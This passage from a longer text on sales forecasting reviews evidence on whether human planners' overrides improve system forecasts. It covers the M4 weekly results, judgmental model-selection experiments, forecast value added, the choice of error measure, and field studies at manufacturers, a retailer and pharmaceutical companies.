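Only one of the six lasso versions beats 6.58. If Godahewa and colleagues had entered in 2018 with any of the other five, they would have finished behind both the top entry and Card on sMAPE. In their favour, the best version is also one of the simplest, and it had the lowest mean sMAPE on two further collections, of cash machine withdrawals and Wikipedia page views. It beat all four of its component models on five of six collections, the exception being solar power. Such consistent results would be hard to get by luck. However, none of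 the five extra collections contains product sales, and the comparison on them does not include Forecast Pro.

Card is a fairer comparison for the manual entry because both teams submitted their forecasts before the actual values were public. Card averages two simple forecasts with a dampened trend and then adjusts the result by fitting another model to it. Its sMAPE was 6.73, and the top entry's was 6.58, about 2.2% lower. The lasso combination later beat the top entry by nearly the same margin. If the 6.58 is Forecast Pro's, the makers' experience, software and manual work together reduced the error by at most 2.2% compared with the best automatic entry on this measure.

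With margins this small, a different test period could change the ranking, and M4 tested each weekly series on only one 13-week period. In Castle and colleagues' tests on the yearly M3 series, one of their methods beat another on sMAPE by 16.00 to 16.10, but lost by 15.91 to 15.61 when they removed the last observation from each series and repeated the test. Godahewa and colleagues tested whether their method's lead over its rivals was statistically significant, but only against methods they had run themselves, so the test did not cover its lead over Forecast Pro.

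The weekly data show only a small difference in accuracy between automatic forecasting and tuning by experts who know nothing about the products. They do not establish which is more accurate. With a difference this small, a company with thousands of SKUs has reason to prefer the automatic method, because it costs little more to run on 10,000 series than on 359.

Newer forecasting models come pretrained on large collections of time series, so a company can apply them to its own data without fitting them first. A low error on M4 would be weak evidence for such a model, because the M4 test data have been public since 2018 and may be in the model's training data. A company would learn more by testing the model on its own recent sales.

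### Can people choose models better than an algorithm?

The M4 entry mixed several kinds of manual work. Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues (2018) isolated one of them, the choice of model, in *Judgmental selection of forecasting models*. They recruited more than 900 people, and 693 completed the task. Most were students, and 90 were forecasting practitioners. The 20 best performers each received £50.

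Each participant worked through 32 monthly series from M3 without knowing where the data came from. Each series had five years of history and four possible exponential smoothing models, which differed only in whether they included a trend and whether they included a seasonal pattern. About half the participants looked at the forecasts from all four models and picked one from a list, a task the researchers call model selection. The others did a task called model-build, in which they ticked one box if they saw a trend and another if they saw a seasonal pattern, and the program used the matching model.

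The algorithm in the comparison picked the model with the lowest Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score similar to Forecast Pro's BIC. The researchers then tested every choice against the next 12 months of actual data.

They had picked the 32 series by hand so that the AIC chose the best of the four models in exactly half of them. This gave the algorithm a higher success rate than normal, since the AIC chose the best model in only 36% of all 1,428 monthly series in M3.

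The results depend on the error measure. In the table, lower is better.

| Way of choosing | MAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 24.52 | 1.104 |
| AIC | 24.59 | 0.971 |
| One person, model selection | 23.48 | 1.031 |
| One person, model-build | 23.30 | 0.982 |
| Average of the AIC's model and one person's | 22.93 | 0.930 |
| Average of the AIC's two best models | 23.12 | 0.921 |
| Average of all four models | 21.96 | 0.985 |
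| Five people, model-build | 21.68 | 0.903 |

On the MAPE, people beat the AIC whether they picked from the list or ticked boxes. On the MASE, people who picked from the list did about 6% worse than the AIC, and people who ticked boxes did about 1% worse, which Petropoulos and colleagues treat as a tie. The MAPE results are somewhat suspect because a random choice also did slightly better than the AIC on that measure. With only 32 series, a few large percentage errors can change the average considerably.

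People and the algorithm also made different mistakes. A model with a trend was best for 44% of the series, but the AIC chose one for only 22%, while the participants who ticked boxes chose one 54% of the time. The AIC probably chose too few trend models because it penalizes complexity. People were also better at avoiding the worst of the four models. Petropoulos and colleagues had expected people to look at the forecast itself and reject one that seemed unreasonable. The AIC cannot do this because it is calculated only from a model's fit to past data and its complexity.

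Because the mistakes differed, giving equal weight to the forecasts from the AIC's model and a participant's model improved accuracy. The MASE fell to 0.930, about 4% below the AIC alone, and the MAPE fell by about 7%. The average had a lower MAPE than the AIC alone in 99% of cases and a lower MASE in 90%. Averaging also limited the errors of poor judges. Among the people who ticked boxes, the worst MASE fell from 1.196 to 1.

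Averaging the two models ranked best by AIC, with no human input, worked about as well as averaging algorithm and person, with a slightly lower MASE and a slightly higher MAPE. Most of the benefit seems to come from not relying on a single model, rather than from involving people. A company that still uses one model per SKU could get much of that benefit by changing a setting or running a short script.

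Groups of people did better than any of the automatic alternatives. Each person votes for one model, and the models' forecasts are averaged in proportion to their votes. If three people choose a model that forecasts 600 units and two choose one that forecasts 650, the group's forecast is 620. Groups of five averaged a MASE of 0.903, 2% below the best automatic combination, and a MAPE of 21.68, just over 1% below the best automatic result on that measure. Adding more people helped up to a group size of about 20.

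Practitioners did no better than students, except on the MASE when they ticked boxes. Differences between participants explained far less of the variation in error than differences between the series. A company is therefore unlikely to gain much by searching for someone unusually good at choosing models, at least when that person knows nothing about the product. The experiment could not measure the benefit of product knowledge, such as knowing that a product has just entered a second country and that its upward trend is likely to continue.

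Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that human experts with the right support may outperform programs such as Forecast Pro and Autobox, but their experiment does not test this directly. Forecast Pro chooses from a wider range of models and supplements its information criterion with rules and tests on withheld data, so it may avoid some of the AIC's mistakes.

### How much there is to gain

Choosing better models could make forecasts much more accurate. Petropoulos and colleagues cite an estimate that knowing the best model for each series would typically improve accuracy by 25–30%. Godahewa and colleagues calculated that picking the best of their four models for each M4 weekly series in hindsight would have given an sMAPE of 5.47, about 15% below the 6.42 of the lasso combination.

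The experiments suggest that neither people nor algorithms can come close to picking the best model in advance. In the 32 monthly series, the model that forecast best was often not the one that had fitted the past best, and five years of history did not contain enough information to identify it. An analyst who works for another hour on the same history probably won't find it. Extra information about the product or averaging several models might help more.

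Choosing models by hand also takes time. Participants in the experiment took about 30 minutes, or just under a minute per series. At that speed, a group of five would need almost 80 person-hours to choose models for 1,000 SKUs. Petropoulos and colleagues therefore recommend group choice only for the least predictable SKUs among the most important 20%. The rest can stay on automatic selection.

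## How to measure whether an override helped

A company can judge an override only if it has kept the system forecast that the planner replaced. If the new figure overwrites that forecast, the company can still calculate the error in the final forecast, but not whether the planner increased or reduced it.

### Building a forecast value added table

In *Alternative Metrics for Forecasting Performance* (2003), Michael Gilliland, a forecasting practitioner who has also worked for SAS, proposed measuring what each step and each participant contributes to a forecast. He called the measure forecast value added. It is the error before a step minus the error after it, so a positive value means the step helped.

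*FVA* (Gilliland, 2013) lists the data needed for the calculation. For each item and period, the company has to save the system forecast, the final forecast and the actual result. With 100 items and weekly forecasts, this comes to 5,200 records a year. The company can reconstruct the naive forecast from past sales. If several people change a forecast in turn, the company also has to save each person's version. It should compare only forecasts made equally far ahead, because next week is usually easier to forecast than next quarter.

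In the earlier example, the SKU had a system forecast of 600 units, a final forecast of 650 and sales of 580. Suppose the planner first raised the forecast to 620, and senior managers then added 30 units, as they do every month. The table extends the example by three months, again using exponential smoothing with an α of 0.2 for the system forecasts.

| Month | Naive | System | Planner | Management (final) | Actual sales |
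|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 600 | 620 | 650 | 580 |
| 2 | 580 | 596 | 626 | 656 | 646 |
| 3 | 646 | 606 | 676 | 706 | 696 |
| 4 | 696 | 624 | 624 | 654 | 604 |

Averaging the size of the misses in each column gives the forecast value added table:

| Step | Average miss in units | Value added over previous step | Value added over naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 67 | – | – |
| System | 45 | +22 | +22 |
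| Planner | 25 | +20 | +42 |
| Management | 35 | −10 | +32 |

The planner reduced the average miss from 45 to 25 units, and the managers then undid half of that gain by raising it to 35. A company that had saved only the system and final forecasts would see the miss fall from 45 to 35 units and conclude that its review process worked.

The measured effect of a late step also depends on the steps before it. If the managers had added their 30 units directly to the system forecast, the average miss would have stayed at 45. Their change made the forecasts worse because the planner had already raised the ones that needed raising. A negative score can therefore mean that two people adjusted for the same news rather than that one of them was uninformed.

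In Gilliland's example, the MAPE is 50% for the naive forecast, 40% for the system forecast and 42% for the final forecast. The final forecast is 8 points better than the naive one, so comparing it only with the naive forecast would not show that the overrides added 2 points of error.

The naive forecast is a useful baseline for this comparison, but few companies would want to use it to plan. If a company sold 1,000 units in the last week of December, the naive method would forecast 1,000 a week for the whole next year. If sales then fell to 100 in the first week of January, the forecast would drop to 100 a week. Gilliland suggests that a company whose process adds no value should use a steadier method, such as a moving average or simple exponential smoothing. For a seasonal product, last month's sales are too easy to beat, so sales in the same month a year earlier are a fairer benchmark.

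Four months of one SKU are far too little evidence to judge the planner's overrides. The planner changed three forecasts and improved two of them, and tossing a coin to choose between the forecasts would do at least that well half the time. Forecast Pro's value added report covers only the previous forecasting period, so a company has to collect the results of many periods before drawing conclusions. *Vandeput's Data Science for Supply Chain Forecasting (book excerpt)* (2021) also recommends separate results for business units whose teams have different information and whose customers buy differently. Averages can hide differences in results. According to Gilliland, the consumer goods company Newell Rubbermaid plotted the value added for each item because the statistical forecast beat the naive one on average but did considerably worse for many items.

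Doherty (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added*, makes the more basic objection that the measure only separates lucky changes from unlucky ones. If a marketing manager raised a forecast because of a new slogan and sales rose for some other reason, the manager would still get credit. This is a fair objection to judging any single override, but a planner who beats the system forecast by a clear margin over hundreds of overrides is unlikely to be merely lucky. The company also benefits from the better forecasts even if some of the reasons were wrong. Doherty, who works for the supply chain software company Lokad, is more convincing in arguing that departments judged by their value added may start changing forecasts just to look useful.

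### How the error measure can decide the verdict

Gilliland's method works with any error measure, but the choice can reverse the result. Suppose that a planner overrides the forecasts for five SKUs:

| SKU | Actual sales | System forecast | Final forecast | System error | Final error | Final error ÷ system error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 90 | 20 units (20%) | 10 units (10%) | 0.50 |
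| B | 100 | 125 | 110 | 25 units (25%) | 10 units (10%) | 0.40 |
| C | 100 | 85 | 95 | 15 units (15%) | 5 units (5%) | 0.33 |
| D | 100 | 120 | 110 | 20 units (20%) | 10 units (10%) | 0.50 |
| E | 10 | 12 | 25 | 2 units (20%) | 15 units (150%) | 7.50 |

The planner's changes raise the MAPE from 20% to 37% but lower the MdAPE from 20% to 10%. They also reduce the total miss from 82 units to 50, or by 39%.

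The planner improved four forecasts and made the fifth, for SKU E, worse. The measures differ in how much weight they give to that error. The forecast for SKU E was only 15 units off, but it accounts for 150 of the 185 percentage points behind the final MAPE. The size of that error doesn't affect the MdAPE, which would still be 10% if the planner had forecast 1,000 units for SKU E. The total error in units is the best guide if a surplus or missing unit costs about the same for every product. If E is an expensive machine and the others are cheap accessories, the company should weight the errors by value, and might find that the planner did more harm than good.

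*Measuring forecasting accuracy* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2013) reports the same conflict in the records of a European maker of household and personal care products. The records contained 6,882 monthly forecasts for 412 SKUs, and the company's experts had changed 4,779 of them. The table covers only the changed forecasts.

| Measure | System forecast | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 47.9% | 56.9% |
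| MAPE without the most extreme 2% of errors | 34.5% | 37.2% |
| MdAPE | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| MASE | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Average relative error | 1.00 | 0.90 |

A manager might have stopped the overrides after reading only the MAPE, or encouraged more of them after reading only the MdAPE. Davydenko and Fildes recommend the measure in the last row.

### The average relative error

To calculate it, the company first finds the average miss of the final forecast and of the system forecast for each SKU, using the same periods for both. It divides the first by the second to get a ratio r. A ratio of 0.8 means that the overrides reduced the average miss for that SKU by 20%. The company then takes the geometric mean of the ratios, in which each SKU counts in proportion to its number of forecasts n:

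average relative error = (r₁^n₁ × r₂^n₂ × … × rₘ^nₘ)^(1 / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ))

Here m is the number of SKUs. In the example, each SKU has one forecast, so the result is the fifth root of 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.33 × 0.50 × 7.50, or about 0.76. On this measure, the planner reduced the error by 24%.

Davydenko and Fildes use a geometric mean because the measure averages ratios. If overrides halve the error for one SKU and double it for another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their ordinary average is 1.25, which would suggest that the overrides did harm overall, but their geometric mean is 1. The MASE has this problem because it is an ordinary average of ratios to the naive forecast's error. For the five SKUs, an ordinary average of the ratios would be 1.85 instead of 0.76.

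The measure also avoids dividing by actual sales. This matters for all products, not just slow sellers, because the MAPE makes upward overrides look worse than they are and downward ones look better. Suppose a planner raises a forecast from 100 to 120. If sales are 140, the override reduces the error by 20 units, or 14% of sales. If sales are 80, it increases the error by 20 units, or 25% of sales. If the planner instead cuts the forecast from 100 to 80, a 20-unit improvement is 33% of sales when sales are 60, and a 20-unit deterioration is 17% when sales are 120. In the company's data, upward overrides increased the MAPE from 38.9% to 61.5%, but their average relative error was 0.96, a slight improvement.

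A planner whose bonus depends on the MAPE also has a reason to forecast low. Davydenko and Fildes repeat an example in which sales are equally likely to take any value between 10 and 50. A forecast of 30 gives the smallest average miss in units, but a forecast of 22 gives a lower MAPE.

The average relative error has weaknesses too. The company has to leave out any SKU for which either forecast was perfect in every period, because its ratio would be zero or impossible to calculate. With only one forecast per SKU, a small change in a small miss can move the result a lot. If the system forecast for SKU E had been 11 instead of 12, the average would have been 0.87 instead of 0.76. The geometric mean of single errors also favours a forecaster who is usually very close and occasionally far off. Davydenko and Fildes simulated two methods whose errors had the same variance, and the one that produced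 more extreme errors came out 31% better. This distortion became negligible once each SKU had more than four forecasts. The example has only one per SKU, so its 0.76 shows how the arithmetic works but would be weak evidence about a real planner.

The measure also gives a slow seller as much weight as a bestseller with the same number of forecasts. It is good for judging whether planners generally improve the forecasts they change, but the total miss weighted by value is more useful for judging whether they reduce the company's costs. Davydenko and Fildes accept that many companies will insist on keeping the MAPE, and advise their forecasters to use the average relative error alongside it for a more accurate picture.

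Counting how often overrides help is simpler, and makes it easier to check whether the result could be due to chance. In the same data, 57% of the overrides improved the forecast (95% confidence interval: 56% to 59%). That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the overrides as independent, although one piece of wrong news can spoil the forecasts for many SKUs in the same month. A count also ignores the size of the gains and losses. In the five-SKU example, it would give the planner a success rate of 80%.

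### Choosing a fair comparison

Even with a good measure, a company can be misled if it compares the forecasts planners changed with the ones they left alone. Planners choose which forecasts to change, and the others may be easier or harder to predict. The three manufacturers studied by Fildes and colleagues are an example. The errors given for them exclude the most extreme 2%.

| What the planners did | MAPE of system forecast | MAPE of final forecast |
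|---|---|---|
| Left the forecast unchanged | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| Raised it | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Lowered it | 46.9% | 26.6% |

When planners raised the system forecasts, the error rose from 29.1% to 39.6%, so on this measure they made the forecasts worse. Comparing only the final forecasts would suggest that raising them worked well, because the unchanged forecasts had an error of 60.5%. That figure is high partly because of some very large percentage errors. The unchanged group's median error was 13.6%, compared with about 20% for the system forecasts in the other two groups.

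A company can measure whether an override helped by comparing it with the system forecast it replaced. This shows the effect of overrides on the forecasts that planners chose to change, but not what would happen if they changed more forecasts.

Comparing a product's accuracy before and after an override can also mislead. Fildes and Goodwin note that planners sometimes make a change because the previous forecast had a large error. A smaller error often follows an unusually large one, so an override made at that moment can seem to have caused an improvement that would have happened anyway.

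A poor system forecast makes the planner look better. When planners at the retailer in the same study lowered a forecast, they reduced the MAPE from 40.9% to 28.5%. The naive forecast, which copies last week's sales, was more accurate than either, with an error of 24.5%. Fildes and colleagues suggest that some overrides there may have been attempts to correct a weak system forecast rather than responses to market news. If so, the company could get the same benefit by improving the model, without paying anyone to correct it every week. Adding a well-tested automatic method to the value added table would show how much the planners would still improve accuracy if the software were better. These comparisons slightly favour the naive forecast, since the companies had only provisional figures for the latest sales when they made their forecasts.

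### Problems with the sales figures

Companies usually compare forecasts with sales, but a demand forecast estimates what customers want to buy, which differs from sales when stock runs out. Suppose the system forecast is 600 units and the planner raises it to 680. Customers want 690, but a late delivery leaves the company with only 610 to sell. Measured against sales, the system forecast is off by 10 units and the planner's by 70. Measured against demand, the system forecast is off by 90 and the planner's by 10.

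Rationing has a similar effect. Doherty gives the example of shops limiting purchases of an essential item during a pandemic. Sales become artificially constant, so a naive forecast can look excellent.

A company can exclude periods with stock-outs from the evaluation. However, stock is most likely to run out when demand is unexpectedly high, which is when an upward override is most useful, so excluding these periods may underrate the planners who foresaw the demand. The company can instead estimate the lost sales, but the result then depends partly on the estimate. It is safest to calculate the results both ways and see whether the conclusion changes.

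A forecast can also change the sales it predicts. Gilliland (2011), in *When poor forecast accuracy is a good thing*, describes a business whose statistical forecast predicted a decline in sales. The forecast prompted the business to act, and sales recovered, so the forecast was useful even though it was wrong. A planner who had overridden it with a higher number would have scored better on accuracy, perhaps without contributing anything to the recovery.

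The opposite can happen when the company orders stock based on the final forecast. If a planner cuts the forecast from 600 to 500, the company may stock only 500 units and sell all of them. The override then looks perfect even if customers wanted 600. Comparing the saved system forecast with actual sales doesn't show how accurate that forecast would have been without the override, because the company would have had more stock to sell.

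Finally, the number in the forecast field may include a safety margin. If a planner expects to sell 580 units but enters 650, and sales are 580, the record shows an error of 70 units even though the planner's expectation was exactly right. The retailer's raised forecasts may partly reflect such margins, since its planners seem to have treated the forecasts as stock targets.

The average signed error, forecast minus actual, can help detect this. In the four-month example, the planner's forecasts were too high by an average of 5 units. The managers' forecasts were too high by an average of 35, and all four were too high. Either deliberate caution or optimism could cause this pattern, and the company would have to ask the managers which it was. It would not need to ask if the expected sales and the safety allowance were recorded in separate fields.

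### What a randomised test would add

Gilliland compares forecast value added to a drug regulator's assessment of a new medicine. The comparison is imperfect because drug trials assign treatment at random, whereas planners ordinarily choose which forecasts to change. Still, a company hardly needs an experiment just to find out whether those changes brought the forecast closer to sales, as long as the forecast did not affect sales, because it can score both the original and the changed forecast against actual sales.

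An experiment is more useful when the forecast affects what the company stocks and sells. Planners could review the forecasts and enter overrides as usual, and the software could then randomly use either the system forecast or the final forecast to place orders. The company would compare stock levels, lost sales and profit between the two groups, including products whose forecasts the planners left unchanged. The average difference would include the forecasts' effects on sales, which a comparison of saved forecasts cannot measure. A few field experiments have measured profit this way.

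The company could instead choose at random which SKUs planners review, to find out whether the review itself is worthwhile. This would also show whether planners pick the right forecasts to change, because a review that misses the worst forecasts would help little even if every override improved its forecast.

In either test, the company should assign whole product groups instead of single SKUs, because a shortage of one product raises sales of its close substitutes. Planners should not know in advance which of their overrides will count, or they may take less care with the others. The company would probably also want to exempt confirmed large orders, since few managers would ignore an order they already had for an experiment. The results would then apply only to the remaining overrides, whose value is less obvious in advance.

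## What field studies of overrides found

In most field studies of overrides, researchers compare a company's saved forecasts, both the system's and the final ones, with actual sales. They do not control which forecasts the planners change. The best-known study covers the three manufacturers and the retailer from earlier sections, all based in Britain. The manufacturers make pharmaceuticals, food and household cleaning products. The results appeared in a 2006 working paper by Fildes and colleagues and then in a journal article, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009).

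### The four-company study

The records run from 2003 to 2005 and give the system forecast, the final forecast and actual sales for each SKU in each period. All the forecasts were for one period ahead, a month at the manufacturers and a week at the retailer.

| Company | Forecasts | SKUs | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 5,165 | 213 | 63% |
| Food | 2,360 | 296 | 92% |
| Household products | 2,803 | 244 | 61% |
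| Retailer, first product group | 12,400 | 191 | 14% |
| Retailer, second product group | 43,340 | 592 | 8% |
| All | 66,068 | 1,536 | 19% |

The retailer supplied 84% of the forecasts, so an average over the whole collection would mainly describe one company. This is also why planners changed only 19% of all the forecasts, although the manufacturers changed 70% of theirs. In their summary of the study, Fildes and Goodwin put the share of changed forecasts at 75%, which is close to the manufacturers' figure.

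Planners made larger changes when they raised a forecast than when they lowered one. At the manufacturers, the median increase was 20% of the system forecast and the median cut was 14%. At the retailer, the figures were 33% and 27%.

The next table shows how these changes affected accuracy. As before, the MAPEs leave out the most extreme 2% of errors.

| Overrides | Number | MAPE, system | MAPE, final | MdAPE, system | MdAPE, final |
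|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

(With the unchanged forecasts, the working paper's counts by direction add up to 66,464 instead of 66,068, a difference too small to matter here.)

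Downward overrides improved accuracy at both kinds of company and on both measures. Upward overrides at the manufacturers lowered the median error but raised the mean, because the typical raised forecast became slightly more accurate while a minority became much worse. For the same group of forecasts, a naive forecast that copied last month's sales would have had a MAPE of 39.8%. On that measure, the planners' changes removed nearly all of the software's advantage over the naive forecast.

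Both the journal article and the working paper found that overrides improved accuracy on average at three of the four companies, that larger overrides tended to help more than small ones, and that upward overrides were less likely to help than downward ones. However, the working paper reports that upward overrides made the MAPE significantly worse at both the manufacturers and the retailer, whereas the 2009 article found no significant change, according to Davydenko and Fildes. The choice of statistical test may explain this difference. The working paper used a paired t-test, which compares average errors, so a few very bad overrides can determine the result. The article used a signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in error by size and so gives extreme cases less influence.

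### What a ban on upward overrides would have gained

Fildes and Goodwin report that overrides at the three manufacturers lowered the MAPE by 3.6 percentage points, and that the improvement would have been "over 20 percentage points" if the companies had banned upward overrides and kept the downward ones. Judging by the working paper's figures, a ban would have cut the error of the companies' forecasts by much less than 20 points, though a reader could easily take the quotation to mean a cut of that size.

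The 3.6 points are an average over all 7,405 forecasts that the manufacturers' planners changed:

(4,013 × (29.1 − 39.6) + 3,392 × (46.9 − 26.6)) / 7,405 = 3.6

Under a ban, the 4,013 raised forecasts would have kept their system values, and the first term would be zero:

(3,392 × 20.3) / 7,405 = 9.3

The figure of over 20 points therefore matches the gain on the downward overrides alone, which the planners had achieved without any ban. A ban would have raised the average gain from 3.6 points to about 9 across the changed forecasts, and from 2.5 points to 6.5 when the unchanged forecasts are included. These results are approximate because the MAPEs leave out extreme errors.

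Going from 3.6 to 9.3 points would still be a large improvement, but only for a company that judges its forecasts by the MAPE. A ban would have made the raised forecasts worse on median error, moving it from 17.6% back up to 20.2%. It would also have stopped planners from entering large orders they already knew about.

### Why the retailer's overrides look so bad

The retailer's overrides, upward and downward combined, increased the MAPE by about 13 points on average. Upward overrides doubled it, and the typical raised forecast was 39% above actual sales. Before planners raised them, these system forecasts had a median error of zero, so as a group they had not needed raising.

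Fildes and Goodwin explain that the retailer's staff often treated the forecast as a stock target, high enough to cover all but the most extreme demand. In 83% of cases, the raised figure was higher than actual sales. That is a strong upward bias for a forecast, but as a stock target it would have given the company enough stock in all of those cases.

The pattern of errors over time fits this explanation. At the retailer, other things being equal, more than half of the previous week's error carried over into a raised forecast, in the same direction. Planners who added a similar margin every week would produce this pattern, but so would planners who never learned from their mistakes. The explanation fits the downward overrides less well, because they left the forecasts almost unbiased. If staff had always added a safety margin, those forecasts should have been too high as well.

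The retailer had never decided how much risk of running out of stock it would accept, and had not checked whether the overrides led to too much stock or too little. Its figures are therefore poor evidence of how well planners predict demand. They are better evidence that a company should define what its forecast means, since other managers were likely to read the numbers as expected sales.

### Wrong-sided overrides and the effect of size

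An override in the right direction can be much too large and still help, as long as it is less than twice the change needed. If the system forecasts 600 units and customers buy 640, raising the forecast to 670 cuts the error from 40 units to 30. Any increase of less than 80 units would reduce the error.

The working paper sorts the overrides by whether they went far enough, too far or in the wrong direction. The figures in brackets show the average change in percentage error, in percentage points, so a negative number is an improvement.

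| Overrides | Right direction, too small | Right direction, too large | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 34% (−16) | 32% (+8) | 34% (+44) |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 47% (−47) | 25% (−15) | 28% (+11) |
| Retailer, raised | 17% (−17) | 32% (+29) | 51% (+54) |
| Retailer, lowered | 46% (−36) | 33% (−1) | 21% (+18) |

When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast, they should have lowered it about a third of the time. At the retailer, the share was half, though many of those increases were probably safety margins.

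Raising a forecast that should have been lowered added 44 points to the manufacturers' percentage error on average, while lowering one that should have been raised added 11. Part of this gap exists because percentage errors exaggerate the harm from increases. The gap is smaller at the median, where the two mistakes added 22 and 11 points.

Bad timing explains few of the wrong-sided overrides at the manufacturers. If planners had been right about an event but wrong about its timing, for example by expecting a promotion to raise sales a month before it did, few overrides in the following month should have been wrong-sided. But 33% of the overrides that followed a wrong-sided one were wrong-sided too, about the same as the overall rate of 32%. For upward overrides, the share was 43%.

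Larger overrides went in the right direction more often. The working paper splits each group at its median size:

| Share in the right direction | Smaller half | Larger half |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, raised | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, lowered | 77% | 82% |

Fildes and colleagues suggest that planners make large overrides only when they trust the information behind them. However, the upward bias of the final forecasts tended to grow with the size of the override. A planner who makes a large upward override is more likely to be right that sales will rise, but also more likely to overestimate the increase.

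Overrides in the same direction as the latest change in sales reduced the median error by 12 points after a fall and by 6 points after a rise, while overrides in the opposite direction made little difference. Fildes and colleagues think the event that prompted the override had often already begun to affect sales. If so, a more responsive model might have achieved some of the same gain. The companies' software was far from the best available, and nobody had properly tuned its settings.

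### Differences between the four companies

The working paper also tests each company's final forecasts for bias with a regression:

actual sales − final forecast = α + β × final forecast + random error

Sales and forecasts are divided by the SKU's usual variation in sales, so that large and small products are comparable. If the forecasts were unbiased, α and β would both be zero, and the size of the forecast would explain none of the error.

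All the companies failed this test, some of them narrowly. The forecast explained 1% to 3% of the variation in errors at the pharmaceutical company, 2% to 7% at the food company and 9% to 17% at the maker of household products. At the retailer, it explained 9% to 10% for lowered forecasts and 30% to 45% for raised ones. The pharmaceutical company had the least bias, even though it told the researchers it preferred to forecast too high.

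Davydenko and Fildes analysed records covering a longer period at one of these manufacturers. Measured by average relative error, downward overrides cut the error by 29% and upward ones by only 4%. Of the 1,385 downward overrides, 66% improved the forecast, compared with 53% of the 3,394 upward ones. The advantage of downward overrides therefore isn't just a result of measuring accuracy with percentage errors.

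### Overrides for promotions

Promotions should be an easy case for planners, because they know the promotional calendar and ordinary exponential smoothing does not use it. Trapero, Pedregal and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of judgmental adjustments in the presence of promotions*, tested this with weekly data from a maker of household products. After removing records with a zero for sales or either forecast, they had 18,096 forecasts for 169 SKUs from October 2008 to July 2011, including 1,515 for weeks with a promotion. They calculated the errors for each SKU and then averaged them over all SKUs.

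| Overrides | Number | MAPE, system | MAPE, final | MdAPE, system | MdAPE, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion, raised | 1,245 | 54.1% | 104.0% | 46.9% | 52.7% |
| Promotion, lowered | 185 | 71.4% | 68.6% | 54.0% | 53.4% |
| No promotion, raised | 9,446 | 47.6% | 61.8% | 31.4% | 32.0% |
| No promotion, lowered | 3,959 | 68.6% | 59.7% | 32.8% | 31.6% |

When planners raised forecasts for a promotion, they nearly doubled the mean error and also increased the median error. They were right that the system forecasts for promotional weeks were too low, typically by 30% of sales, but their final forecasts were typically too high by 16%. This cut the bias by about half, so the added error probably came from misjudging which promotions would sell well and adding large amounts to some that barely increased sales.

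The 185 downward overrides in promotional weeks are a partial exception to the usual pattern. They improved both percentage measures slightly, but when Trapero and colleagues scaled errors by each SKU's variation in sales, the average error rose from 1.11 to 1.22. The number of cases is small, and planners had little reason to cut a forecast for a promotion.

*Demand Forecasting in the Presence of Systematic Events* (Abolghasemi, Eshragh and colleagues, 2019) describes two cases where overrides for promotions seem to have worked. The cases cover one product at each of two large Australian food and drink companies, with 100 weeks of data for one and 120 for the other. In both, the final forecasts followed the promotional peaks visibly better than the system forecasts did.

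The size of the promotions probably explains much of the difference. At the Australian companies, average sales in promotional weeks were more than 20 times those in other weeks, so almost any increase would have improved a system forecast that ignored the promotion. At the company that Trapero and colleagues studied, sales in promotional weeks were typically less than one and a half times the system forecast, so a planner could easily add too much.

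Even the Australian overrides did worse than a model that included the promotions. Abolghasemi and colleagues built a regression with codes for types of promotion, such as a deep discount with a display at the shop entrance, and tested it on the last 20 weeks of data for each of two products. Compared with the companies' final forecasts, the model reduced the average miss in units by 47% for one product and by more than half for the other. The MAPE fell by only 11% and 14%, probably because this measure weights quiet weeks as heavily as promotional ones. Two products are little evidence, but Trapero and colleagues also found that a model of past promotions had lower errors on average than either the system or the final forecasts. In a follow-up, *On the identification of sales forecasting models in the presence of promotions*, Trapero, Kourentzes and Fildes report that another promotional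 model substantially outperformed the experts.

These comparisons suggest that planners often beat the software because they have information the model lacks. Forecasts of the semiconductor market show something similar, although the experts make their own forecasts instead of overriding a program's. Steinmeister and Pauly (2024), in *Human Vs. Machines*, found that the experts did well against models that used only the official data available at the time. Once the models also received newer data, they outperformed the experts.

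Planners can still have information that is not in the promotional model. Trapero and colleagues got their lowest errors by combining the planners' judgement with the model.

### Pharmaceutical companies

Several studies come from the pharmaceutical and healthcare industries, and they disagree about whether overrides help overall. The oldest is a series by Mathews and Diamantopoulos, published between 1986 and 1992, on one healthcare company in the UK. According to Feddersen's *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), the overrides in that series improved accuracy overall but made the forecasts too optimistic, and large changes helped more often than small ones. The company's managers were also good at spotting inaccurate system forecasts. The working paper on the four companies adds that the improvement was sometimes only marginal.

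Franses and Legerstee studied a pharmaceutical company's sales forecasts and reached a less favourable conclusion. They reported in 2009 that experts had changed about 90% of the forecasts, and concluded in a 2010 article that the changed forecasts were no better than the originals. Davydenko and Fildes point out that this conclusion depends on the root mean square percentage error, which squares each percentage error before averaging, so one forecast with a 300% error counts as much as 900 forecasts with 10% errors. A measure less sensitive to extremes might have shown a benefit on the same records.

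*Information use in supply chain forecasting* reports that a 2007 case study by Goodwin and colleagues also found that the benefits of overrides at a pharmaceutical company were slight and often negative. In 2021, Fildes and Goodwin published another detailed case study of a UK pharmaceutical company. According to Feddersen, large cuts improved the forecasts, while increases, especially small ones, made them less accurate on average. The results resemble those at the three manufacturers more than a decade earlier.

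### Overrides of machine-learning forecasts

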